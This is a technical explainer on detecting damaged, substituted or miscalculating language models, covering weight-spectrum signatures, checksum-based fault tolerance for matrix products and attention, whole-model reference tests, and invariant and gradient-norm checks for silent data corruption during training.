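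A different entropy does follow the norms. It is computed from the singular values of a matrix whose rows are the vectors of all tokens at one layer. Dividing each squared singular value by the total of the squares gives a set of shares, and the entropy of these shares is low when the vectors lie mostly along a few directions. From layer to layer, changes in this entropy had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in the first token's norm (standard deviation 0.18 between models). Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues explain this by proving that the largest share is at least M/(M + R), where M is the squared norm of the first token and R is the total squared norm of the others. When the first token's norm is 1,000 times that of each of 100 others, one direction holds at least 99.99% of the total, and the entropy cannot exceed about 0.0015 nats, out of a possible 4.6. In such layers, a monitor that tracked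 both quantities would learn little more than it would from one.

### Heavy-tailed weight spectra

Spectra can be computed from the weights alone, while norms and attention entropies require running the model on some input. For a weight matrix W, the eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of its singular values. Before training, when the weights are random, these eigenvalues fall within a limited range. Training makes some of them much larger than the rest, and the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ then falls off roughly as λ^(−α). Researchers call such a distribution heavy-tailed, and a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail.

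Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, a paper at the data-mining conference KDD, estimate the exponent with a formula known as the Hill estimator. With the eigenvalues sorted from smallest (λ₁) to largest (λₙ), it uses the largest k of them:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ / λₙ₋ₖ), summed over i = 1 to k

They set k to half of n. If the eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4 and 8, then k = 2, the sum is ln(8/2) + ln(4/2) = 2.08, and α is 1.96.

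Multiplying the whole matrix by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100 and keeps their ratios the same, so α doesn't change. Reordering the hidden units shuffles the rows or columns of W, which doesn't change its singular values. α is therefore unaffected by two common function-preserving transformations, which rewrite the weights without changing any output. Rescaling individual hidden units can also preserve every output, but it can change α. Suppose each eigenvalue in the example belongs to one hidden unit, and somebody doubles the last unit's incoming weights and halves its outgoing weights. In a ReLU network the outputs stay the same, but the eigenvalue of 8 becomes 32 and α falls to 1.58.

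The exponents (α) change very little in post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Zhang, Liu and colleagues plot an example in which Llama-3.1 and its post-trained variant Tulu-3 have almost identical spectra, both with α of about 2.85, while Llama-2's spectrum is clearly different. In a training run they followed, the pattern of exponents across layers had settled by about step 16,000.

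To compare whole models, the method computes the exponent α for seven types of matrix in every layer. For each type, it takes the rank correlation between the two models' lists of exponents, and then it averages the seven results. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B scored at least 0.97 against the original. In a test on 128 models derived from eight known base models, assigning each model to the base with the highest score was right for 126 of them (98.44%). The method can also compare models of different depths. When the layers of Llama-3.2-3B were matched in order to those of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the mismatch was less than a third of that for an unrelated Qwen model.

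The classification task was easier than most real questions about lineage, because the true parent was always among the eight candidates. Deciding whether two models are related at all requires a threshold, and no threshold cleanly separates the related pairs from the unrelated ones. The original LLaMA-7B, which counts as unrelated because its developer trained Llama-2 separately, scored 0.92 against Llama-2-7B. A copy of Llama-2-7B with 30% of its weights pruned scored only 0.89, and a merged model scored 0.80 to 0.87 against its three parents.

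Zhang, Liu and colleagues used the study's largest collection, 499 models, to test whether spectra can predict benchmark scores. They predicted each model's scores from those of the three models with the most similar spectra. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the predictions were off by about two points on average. This suggests that spectra carry information about quality as well as ancestry, though a leaderboard contains many related fine-tuned models, and some of the accuracy probably comes from matching models to their relatives.

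The signature tolerates change, which helps in tracing lineage but is a serious weakness in detecting damage. Adding random noise as large as the normal spread of each matrix's weights, which should ruin a language model, still left the similarity score at about 0.98. The exponents rose with the noise but kept roughly the same order across layers, and the score is a rank correlation, which uses only the order. An operator looking for corruption should compare the raw exponents with those of a trusted copy.

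### Which regularities suit which alarm?

The table groups the regularities by what they depend on. The first column lists patterns shared by most trained transformers, because hardly any hold for every design.

| Quantity | Shared by most trained models | Particular to a model or its family | Dependent on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream length | Growth with depth in pre-norm designs | Amount of growth and where it happens | Higher during reasoning; spread of 2% to 4% on similar prompts |
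| First token | Massive activations and sinks in most pre-norm designs | Layer of the jump and entries affected | Strength of the sinks |
| Attention entropy | No common profile | Profile over layers | Values in dynamic heads; ceiling set by text length |
| Weight spectra | Heavy tails | Exponent of each matrix | None |

The shared patterns can reveal only severe damage. Detecting a substitution requires the quantities in the second column, along with other weight statistics such as the standard deviations of each layer's attention matrices. An operator needs either a fixed set of prompts or a separate normal range for each kind of task to monitor the quantities that depend on the input. Some monitors track differences between neighbouring layers instead.

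The statistics in the middle column mostly identify a model's family rather than a single checkpoint. Fine-tuning leaves the spectral exponents nearly unchanged, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found attention sinks also survive it. An attacker's fine-tuned copy would probably inherit both, so detecting it depends on comparing its small differences from the trusted checkpoint with those that harmless updates produce.

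## How are bit flips and faulty arithmetic detected while a model runs?

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's arithmetic, has invariants that hold exactly, unlike the approximate regularities described so far. Engineers use the exact invariants to catch faults that arise after an operator has verified the file's hash and loaded the model.

### How a number goes wrong

Cosmic rays, electromagnetic interference and Rowhammer, the rapid-reading attack behind the GPUHammer results, can all flip bits in memory. Server memory usually has error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that typically let it repair one flipped bit in a stored word and detect two. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) points out that a substantial share of real memory faults exceed what such codes can handle, and that attackers have bypassed the codes.

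ECC also doesn't help with faults in the circuits that do arithmetic. A worn or badly made chip may multiply two correct numbers and return a wrong answer without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, notes that Google, Meta and Alibaba have all seen it at scale.

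The damage depends mainly on which bit flips. A floating-point number has a sign, a mantissa (its digits) and an exponent, and its size is the mantissa times 2 to the power of the exponent. A flip in the mantissa changes the number by at most half. A flip in the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves it. A flip in the top exponent bit causes the 65,536-fold change described earlier for float16, the common 16-bit format. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format that gives more of its bits to the exponent, the factor is 2¹²⁸, so the flip turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶. In both formats, the top exponent bit is 1 only for numbers of size 2 or more. Nearly all weights are smaller, so a flip in this bit nearly always makes a weight enormous.

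An enormous value dominates every sum it enters, and RMSNorm then makes the other entries negligible, as it does around a massive activation.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three language models. In Phi-3.5-mini, flips in the top exponent bit of float16 activations cut accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84% to 63%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%. Of the four number formats they compared, quantized integers recovered best and bfloat16 worst.

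A miscalculated activation directly affects one pass through the model, but a damaged weight affects every pass until somebody repairs it. On a programming test, the three models averaged 42.4% without faults, 40.2% when a computation went wrong while the model processed the prompt, and 38.2% when a weight was damaged.

### Checking a multiplication by its sums

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984, checks a matrix product without repeating it. To check C = AB, add up each column of A, multiply the resulting row of sums by B, and compare the result with the column sums of C. The two must agree, because adding the rows before the multiplication gives the same result as adding them afterwards. Take

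A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], so that AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by B gives 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72. The columns of AB add up to the same values, 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.

Suppose a fault changes the 50 to 58. The second column then adds up to 80 instead of 72, an error of 8. To find the row, the checker uses a second checksum that counts the first row once, the second row twice, and so on. The weighted column sums of A are 7 and 10, so the weighted sum of the product's second column should be 7×6 + 10×8 = 122. Instead it is 22 + 2×58 = 138. The excess of 16 is twice the error of 8, so the error is in row 2, and subtracting 8 from that entry restores the correct value.

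With additional sums, a check can also detect errors that cancel within a column. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) uses as a baseline a scheme that keeps plain and weighted sums along both rows and columns. This scheme can correct any errors confined to two rows and two columns.

The extra work is small for large matrices, but Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, measured a slowdown of roughly 6% to 13% in language models. Huang and colleagues suggest checking only the layers whose output vector is the same length as their input or shorter, because faults in layers that shrink the vector did the most harm. They estimate that protecting these layers, which account for about 31% of the multiplication work, would prevent 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy.

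### When the weights were already wrong

In a language model, A might hold activations and B the weights. Suppose a memory fault changes the 7 in B to a 5 before the multiplication. The product is then [[15, 22], [35, 50]], and its columns add up to 50 and 72. Multiplying A's column sums by the damaged B also gives 50 and 72. The check passes because the chip multiplied correctly, even though the weights were wrong.

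Catching this requires a checksum saved while the weights were intact. The ABFT rule also works across rows: A times the row sums of B must equal the row sums of AB. The row sums of the original B are 11 and 15, so an operator who saved them would expect the product's rows to add up to 41 and 93. The rows actually add up to 37 and 85, so the check fails.

Many ABFT designs rely on other defences to protect stored data. *ReaLM* (2025), which uses a statistical version of ABFT, assumes that ECC handles memory faults and that every number arrives intact.

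An operator can also check the stored weights directly. *SANAI* (2026) compares two ways to do this. The first applies an error-detecting code to the weights' bits and catches any single bit flip. The second checks a quantity calculated from the weights' values and misses most flips in the low-order bits. It also misses sign-bit flips, because they change an 8-bit weight by exactly 128, which leaves that quantity unchanged.

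A language model caches activations for earlier tokens and rereads them at each new token. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors too small for their checks to detect entered this cache and spread to later tokens. The digests proposed in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* can't catch these errors, because the values were already wrong when the system computed the digest.

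### Rounding makes the check statistical

The checksum rule holds exactly in integer arithmetic, but floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, so the two sums differ slightly even on a fault-free chip. The operator has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. The classical threshold is K·u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the format's relative rounding error. Its derivation is valid only when K·u is at most 0.01, but K·u is about 32 for 4,096 products in bfloat16.

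Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, therefore measured the null distribution instead. He ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications in bfloat16, which gave about 80 million differences between row sums. He then fitted a curve to the largest differences and extrapolated it to a threshold that should produce one false alarm per million multiplications. At that threshold, the check caught 76% of single flips in the exponent bits of the product, below the 90% target he set before collecting data. It caught 78% of sign flips, 5% of flips in the upper mantissa bits and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits. Lowering the threshold would not help catch flips in the lowest bits, because the errors they cause are smaller than the rounding noise.

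A model with 32 layers and seven weight multiplications in each performs 224 of them per pass. Even at one false alarm per million multiplications, a false alarm would come about every 4,500 passes if all the multiplications were the size tested. The test used random matrices on a single type of graphics card, and Khosla warns against applying the same threshold to other hardware.

His first analysis missed some of the worst faults. Certain exponent flips made the difference between the sums infinite or undefined, so comparing it with the threshold returned false. A detector has to explicitly treat such values as alarms.

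### Carrying the check through attention

An attention head computes softmax(QKᵀ)V, where Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices. The softmax turns each row of scores in QKᵀ into shares of attention by exponentiating every score and dividing by the total of the row's exponentials. A simple checksum of the scores no longer matches after the softmax, because the exponential of a sum is not the sum of the exponentials. Checking the two matrix multiplications separately would leave the softmax unprotected and require the chip to store the whole table of scores, which fast attention programs avoid.

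Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, propose a single check for the whole calculation, called Flash-ABFT. It treats the table of attention shares as the matrix A and V as the matrix B. For query i, with score s_ik for token k, the check is

check(i) = Σₖ exp(s_ik) · (sum of row k of V) / Σₖ exp(s_ik)

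and it should equal the sum of the head's output for that query. Suppose two tokens have shares of 0.25 and 0.75 and value vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4). The output is (2.5, 3.5), which adds up to 6. The value vectors add up to 3 and 7, and 0.25×3 + 0.75×7 is also 6. In practice, the chip appends the row sums to V as an extra column and processes them like any other column.

In simulated chip designs, the checking circuits increased area by up to 5.3% and energy use by less than 1.9%, not counting memory. Titopoulos and colleagues flipped single bits in the chip's registers while it ran the first attention layer of four language models. The check detected 96.9% to 98.9% of these flips. Another 0.6% to 2.7% hit the checker itself and caused false alarms.

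These rates are hard to reconcile with the formula, which cannot detect errors in the attention shares. The extra column uses the same shares as the rest of V, so an error in a share changes the output and the check equally. If a fault raised the share of 0.25 to 0.5, both would come to 6.75. The registers tested included those that hold the queries, where a flip would produce this kind of error.

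*FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines checksums with value ranges. Plain and weighted checksums locate and correct errors in the multiplications, as in the example above. The method checks the exponentials using the rule that the exponential of a sum equals the product of the exponentials. If two scores are 1 and 2, their checksum is 3, and e³ must equal e¹ × e².

The method checks only that the total the softmax divides by falls within a range. The program subtracts the row's largest score from every score, so each exponential is at most 1 and the largest is exactly 1. The total must therefore lie between 1 and the number of tokens (the method uses a slightly tighter lower limit). With 512 tokens, a fault that changes the total from 20 to 40 passes this check and halves every share in the row. Dai and colleagues accept such errors because the head still favours the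 same tokens.

The complete scheme slowed attention by 13.9% on average. At a rate of one computational error per ten million bits, its checksums covered 92.5% of errors, compared with 48% for a traditional checksum. They did better because they keep eight interleaved sums per row instead of one, so errors in the same row usually fall into different sums. The checks again had to allow for rounding, but tolerances below 0.4 caused false alarms and tolerances above 0.5 let real errors through. The softmax protection detected 97.2% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, and a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary recalculation.

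### Testing the whole model with a fixed input

LM-Fix checks the output of the model's final layer rather than individual multiplications. While the model is intact, the operator runs a fixed test input through it and stores that output. Later the operator runs the same input again and compares the two outputs exactly. If any number differs, something in the model has changed.

Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped 500,000 single bits in each of ten models. With a test input of 200 tokens, the method detected 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips, depending on the model, and just under 95% on average. Running the test after every prompt added 1% to 7.7% to the running time. With a one-token input, the method detected only 8% to 48% of flips, while with 1,000 tokens it detected at least 96.8% but added up to 29% to the running time. Longer inputs work better because a tiny change is more likely to survive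 rounding and reach the output. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text.

The test doesn't have to run after every prompt. Tahmasivand and colleagues note that Rowhammer experiments on graphics cards took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce an effective flip, so occasional tests may be enough against that attack. But they will miss a brief arithmetic fault that corrupts a user's answer and disappears before the next test runs. ABFT, by contrast, checks the user's own calculation.

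Exact comparison only works if a healthy model produces the same bits every time. Floating-point addition makes this difficult because the result depends on the order in which numbers are added. In float16, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice still gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Different chips and software versions add numbers in different orders, and the order can also change when a server processes several prompts together. Khosla found identical bits on repeated runs in all 44 cases he tried on one machine, and stresses that this result holds only for that combination of chip, driver and software.

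An operator should therefore record the reference on the machine that will run the test, and record it again after each software update, once a hash or signature confirms that the weights are intact. Allowing a small tolerance instead would avoid some false alarms, but it would make the exact check a statistical one and miss the smallest flips.

### Finding the damaged part

Reloading the whole model after an alarm can be slow on a small device with a poor connection, so *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) locates the damage first. If a clean copy is available, the method gives both models the same inputs and compares the residual stream after each block. The two streams should agree up to the damaged block. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) fell to 0.85 at block 9, and to 0.55 at the damaged matrix inside it. The method then hashes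 the suspect matrices and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ. Even two clean runs differed slightly because of rounding, so *BitFlipScope* sets the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of clean differences.

Without a clean copy, the method changes how much each block contributes. A block normally adds its output F(h) to the residual stream h. The method replaces this with

new h = h + α·F(h)

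and tries values of α from 0.6 to 1.4, one block at a time. For a healthy block, the model's loss changes little. For a damaged block, it rises sharply when α is above 1 and falls when α is below 1, because the model does better with less of that block. The method adds up the sizes of these changes and flags any block whose total lies far above the median.

Karamat and colleagues used changes in a model's loss to locate the block containing a flipped bit. Their method found the right block in all eight single-fault tests, four on each of two Llama models. Removing that block's contribution restored much of the lost performance. In the smaller model, one flip had cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 61% to 3.2%, and removing the block brought it back to 51%. However, the researchers chose bits whose flips had a large effect. A less harmful flip would change the loss less and be harder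 to locate.

### Exact checks and range checks

A range check detects a fault only if it pushes a value outside the normal range. Ranger, an earlier method described in *RangeGuard* (2026), records the normal range of each layer's activations and restricts later values to it. In language models, the first token has massive activations. Unless that token has its own range, the range for all tokens must include them, and the check will miss a fault that makes an ordinary activation equally large.

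The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also provides a range, since no entry of AB can be larger than the length of its row in A times the length of its column in B. In the earlier example, the second row of A, (3, 4), has length 5 and the second column of B, (6, 8), has length 10. Their entry can be at most 50, so the corrupted value of 58 is impossible. To save time, Altenbernd and colleagues use one limit for the whole product, the longest row times the longest column, which is also 50 here. A fault that turned the 22 into 40 would then go unnoticed, although a checksum would catch it. The limit is much looser for large matrices. The dot product of two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries is typically about one sixty-fourth of the limit, so an entry could grow sixtyfold and still pass.

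Even so, the limit retained 99% of the checksums' detection ability in four ordinary language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it added 87% less time for checking. Neither method raised a false alarm. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the checksums' tolerance for rounding makes them about as loose as the limit. The limit retained only 55% of the checksums' detection ability for the router in Mixtral, a model that sends each token to a few of its eight "expert" subnetworks. The router picks the experts with the highest scores, so a small error can change the choice while every score stays within the limit.

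That comparison used flips at random bit positions, and defective chips may behave differently. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor and examined 600 million corrupted values. Half had become zero, and only 1% were infinite or undefined. Among the rest, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit, and the exponent bits flipped least often. Zero lies within any normal range of activations, so a range check would miss half of these corruptions. A checksum can catch a zero if the value it replaced was large enough to distinguish the change from rounding error. In the example, replacing the 22 with zero lowers the second column's sum from 72 to 50.

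An attacker can also flip bits while keeping every weight within its normal range, so an operator who expects an attack needs an exact check against values saved beforehand.

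## Can invariants catch silent errors during training?

Training changes the weights at every step, so an operator can't detect errors by comparing them with saved values. The conservation laws give little help because most developers train with Adam. The operator can still check rules about how a correct training program behaves. These checks catch most of the software bugs researchers have tested them on, usually within a step. The operator can also watch whether quantities such as the gradient norm stay in their normal range. This catches a faulty chip that produces enormous numbers, but usually misses one whose errors are modest.

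### Learning rules from correct runs

Software engineers have long inferred rules from working programs. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues introduced in 1999, runs a program on many inputs and records its variables at chosen points. It starts with a list of possible relations, such as "x is less than y", and discards any that a run contradicts. Engineers call the remaining relations likely invariants, a kind of empirical invariant. One might be that a loop's index stays below the length of the list it reads, and a later violation would probably mean a bug. Others hold only because of the inputs chosen. If every test list had fewer than 100 entries, Daikon could infer that as a rule too, and a longer list would set off a false alarm. A later tool, Oathkeeper, infers rules about events instead of variables to find silent failures in systems that run on many machines.

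Training a large model also involves many machines, and its failures can be just as hard to notice. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one such failure in BLOOM-176B, a language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs were arranged in groups, and each GPU in a group held a slice of every large matrix and a full copy of the small normalization weights. A bug in the training library applied gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, only to the copy on the first GPU in each group. The copies diverged while the loss looked normal, and nobody noticed for ten days.

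A rule that the copies must be equal would have exposed the bug immediately, but it has to exclude the sliced matrices, which are supposed to differ between GPUs. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to learn both rules and when they apply. It records calls to library functions, changes to the model and its optimizer (the component that updates the weights), and context such as the step number and the GPU. It stores only a hash of each array of numbers, because saving the whole model at every step would be far too slow.

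TrainCheck then fits the records to five templates. One requires two quantities to stay equal. Another requires one event to happen during another. For example, a call to the optimizer's update function must change the weights. A third requires calls to happen in a certain order, such as clearing the old gradients before computing new ones. For each candidate rule, TrainCheck collects the cases where the rule holds and the cases where it fails, and looks for a condition that separates them.

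In a sample run, the rule "weights on different GPUs are equal", applied without conditions, failed 38 times for every time it held. A tool that kept only the most reliable rules would have discarded it. From a two-GPU run of a small model, TrainCheck inferred that the rule always held for weights marked as unsliced. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM bug, the alarm came in the third step, one step after clipping first took effect. A difference of 10⁻⁸ in a single weight is enough to change the hash.

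TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced real errors within one step. Alarms on the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together caught two, and in both the model had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck missed a program that stopped early because it had miscounted its steps and another that saved its model incorrectly, because it doesn't record the variables involved. It also helped uncover six previously undiagnosed bugs.

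On 63 programs without known bugs, the false-positive rate stayed below 2% when the rules came from five or six example programs, and below 5% when they came from two or three. Rules from just one example leave an engineer with more false alarms to sort out. For one of the newly diagnosed bugs, such rules produced 100 violations, of which 52 were genuine. Another 26 arose because the example called ReLU and this model didn't need to, so the rules reflected an accident of the example, as with Daikon's short lists.

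### Comparing a run with a trusted one

Many training bugs appear when engineers split a model across GPUs, and a single-GPU version of the same program is easier to get right. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs one training step of both versions with the same weights and data. It reassembles the slices from the multi-GPU run and compares the two versions' activations and gradients, module by module, using the relative error ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖.

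Two correct versions also differ slightly, because they add numbers in different orders. To set the allowed difference, TTrace runs the single-GPU version twice, the second time with its input changed by about one rounding error, and records how much each array changes. The theory requires that no layer greatly amplify a small change, which the TTrace paper proves for transformer layers with standard random starting weights. The relative error in the activations then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For the two bugs plotted in the paper, errors reached about 100 times the rounding error, while those in correct programs stayed within a small multiple of it.

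A bug in an early layer distorts everything after it. To locate the bug, TTrace overwrites the input of every module with the same values in both versions, so that only the faulty module produces different results. It detected all 11 known bugs that its developers collected from NVIDIA's training software, and three new ones. TTrace found one of the known bugs in 54 seconds, whereas training both versions until their losses differed by 3% took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes.

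Comparing a run with a trusted one can miss a mistake that both share. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plumbline* that this can happen when a training framework first supports a new model, because all of its runs use the same new code. Their system, which Amazon uses in production, takes its references for that code from the model's official release. It compares the gradients from one step with the reference and raises an alarm if they differ by more than four times the measured noise. The difference reached 3.44 times the noise in runs without known defects and started at 4.35 times in the defective runs that failed. This gap is much narrower than TTrace's two examples suggest.

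Across five models and three frameworks, Wen and colleagues found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Checks that compared one part of training with a reference were the first to find 29 of the silent problems, while checks of whole runs for crashes, stalls and instability were the first to find only one. In one silent case, loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b transposed a matrix (swapped its rows and columns) in each of its 32 expert subnetworks. The matrices were square, so their shapes still fitted. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed as stable. Transposing a matrix changes neither its norm nor its singular values, so no norm profile or spectrum of those weights would have revealed the mistake.

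*TrainVerify* (2025) avoids thresholds by proving that the plan for splitting a model is mathematically equivalent to the original model. But neither such a proof nor a one-step test before training can detect a chip that starts to miscalculate weeks later.

### How often chips corrupt a training run

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. It also cites Meta, which attributed six interruptions to such corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate at ByteDance, with 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Most of these incidents did not trigger the usual alarms for infinite or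 undefined values.

Testing the chips beforehand doesn't solve the problem. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many faults occur only with particular data. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in only some of them, and at different steps, whereas a software bug would normally cause a spike at the same step in every run.

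TrainCheck's rule that copies must be equal can't catch every such fault either. GPUs usually combine their gradients before each update, so a gradient corrupted on one GPU can introduce the same error into every GPU's copy of the weights, and the copies still match.

### Alarms on gradient norms and attention logits

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained small LLaMA models on one GPU and flipped bits in the inputs to its matrix-multiplication instructions to see how faults affect the usual training statistics. In the 60-million-parameter model, they injected faults at random in one step out of ten. Flips in the sign bit and the mantissa had no noticeable effect. Of the eight exponent bits in bfloat16, only the five highest had a measurable effect on the loss.

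The gradient norm was normally about 2. Some faults in the backward pass, which computes gradients, raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and a few made it infinite. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, never did this. However, some forward-pass faults in the multiplication that appears to produce the attention logits (a head's scores before the softmax) raised the largest logit to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. Altenbernd and colleagues consider such a jump a strong sign of corruption, because logits otherwise change smoothly from step to step. A jump in the gradient norm is less conclusive, since the norm sometimes spikes in healthy training.

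Gradient clipping limits the damage. When the gradient's norm exceeds the limit, here 1, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by the limit divided by the norm. But if the norm is infinite, that factor is zero. Clipping then discards every healthy gradient along with the corrupted one, and the weights move only by momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. In a large job, one bad GPU could waste the work that thousands of others did for that step.

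Altenbernd and colleagues therefore built a detector that watches the size of the updates as well. It computes the root-mean-square update that Adam makes in each group of weights, and calls the largest of these R. It raises an alarm if

ΔR > μ / (α·√ΔG)

where ΔR is the size of the change in R since the previous step, μ the average of ΔR during the early warm-up steps, ΔG the rise in the gradient norm before clipping, and α a sensitivity setting. With α = 0.05, a rise in the norm from 2 to 3 puts the threshold at 20μ, and a rise from 2 to 102 lowers it to 2μ. If the norm falls or stays the same, ΔG is zero and the threshold is infinite, so the rule can't fire at all. A separate rule sets off the alarm whenever the norm is infinite or undefined.

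After an alarm, training goes back and repeats the step. A healthy step should give the same ΔR again, while a corrupted one will most likely give a different value. Altenbernd and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps. Faults occurred about every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps each. The table gives the final loss for each model.

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults, with repeated steps |
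|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The detector slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs. But the test used the two multiplications and the bit positions that had done the most visible harm, and it switched the fault off while a step was repeated.

### What real defective machines do

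Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, and paired each with a healthy one running the same training program. The program was deterministic, so every difference came from a fault. Individual results inside the network were sometimes wrong by factors of thousands or more. The gradients were much less affected. When both machines were given the same weights at the start of each step, the largest gradient error on any machine was 5.1% of the true gradient's norm, and on 12 of the 15 machines the error never reached 2%.

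An error of that size barely changes the gradient's norm. If the true gradient has norm 2, the error has length 0.102. If the error points in an unrelated direction, the norm becomes √(2² + 0.102²), or about 2.003. Even if it pointed along the gradient, the norm would rise only to about 2.1.

When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate during pretraining, the loss looked the same as on a healthy machine, but the weights moved steadily away from those trained on the healthy machine. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most machines, although some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that a fault only shifts training onto a slightly different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then makes the paths diverge.

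Silent errors can change a model's weights without making it perform worse. Models fine-tuned on most of the faulty machines scored about as well as those from healthy ones, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But during fine-tuning on one set of questions, the loss spiked on a few machines. On one of them, the spike came near the end, and the finished model scored zero instead of 91%.

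Checksums on matrix products did not detect these faults reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues infer that the faults lay outside the matrix-multiplication units. This is plausible because Zheng and colleagues found in the ByteDance study that units for complex mathematical functions fail more often. Experiments that corrupt only matrix multiplications may therefore represent real defects poorly.

Real defects sometimes produce large spikes. Lei and colleagues show one in a job on about 10,000 GPUs, where the gradient norm and the loss both jumped. They also repeated one faulty multiplication about 920,000 times. When it went wrong, the chip returned infinity, a large number with the wrong sign, or a number close to zero. An alarm for infinite values would catch only the first of these errors.

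### Which faults leave lasting damage

A fault that is easy to see in the loss may do little lasting harm. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in the outputs of each part of a transformer block in two small models, and measured both the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained when training ended. Faults in the value vectors and MLP layers caused some of the largest immediate rises, but these faded. Faults in the query and key vectors barely moved the loss at the time but left some of the largest differences at the end. The softmax hides these faults because the attention weights still add up to one, but the model then learns from the wrong tokens.

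In the backward pass, the location of a fault mattered less than the size of the gradients it affected. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) in bfloat16 has a 0 in its fifth-lowest exponent bit, and flipping that bit multiplies the gradient by 65,536. Multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ raises the gradient to 2⁻⁵, where the same bit is 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536 instead. Training then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. Xia and colleagues use this scaling as one part of their defence. Another part calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results.

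The third part, a norm check, measures how much the residual stream grows when a block adds its output and compares this with the growth on other GPUs at the same step. On Llama 3.2 1B, it caught 17 of 48 faults that corrupted ten numbers each and 41 of 48 that corrupted 100,000, with no false alarms in 200 clean steps. A lower threshold caught all 96 faults but gave false alarms in 16.5% of clean steps.

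Xia and colleagues also ran Altenbernd's detector on this model. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per fault, unprotected training broke down, but the detector kept the final loss within 0.006 of a fault-free run. With ten corrupted numbers per fault, the detector reduced the excess loss only from 0.017 to 0.011. Xia and colleagues' own method removed nearly all of the excess loss in both cases. They had an interest in their method doing well, but a detector that depends on jumps in the gradient norm should do worse on small faults.

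### What a norm check sees

A gradient norm is the square root of a sum of squares, so a few corrupted entries change it noticeably only if their combined magnitude is comparable to that of all the other entries together. In a model with a billion weights and a gradient norm of 2, a typical entry is about 0.00006, and a single entry would have to reach about 0.9 to raise the norm by a tenth. A bit flip that multiplies one typical entry by 65,536 would be obvious, but one that multiplies it by 256 would bring it only to 0.016 and raise the norm by about 0.003%. A fault early in the backward pass can corrupt many entries at once, which can make it easier to detect.

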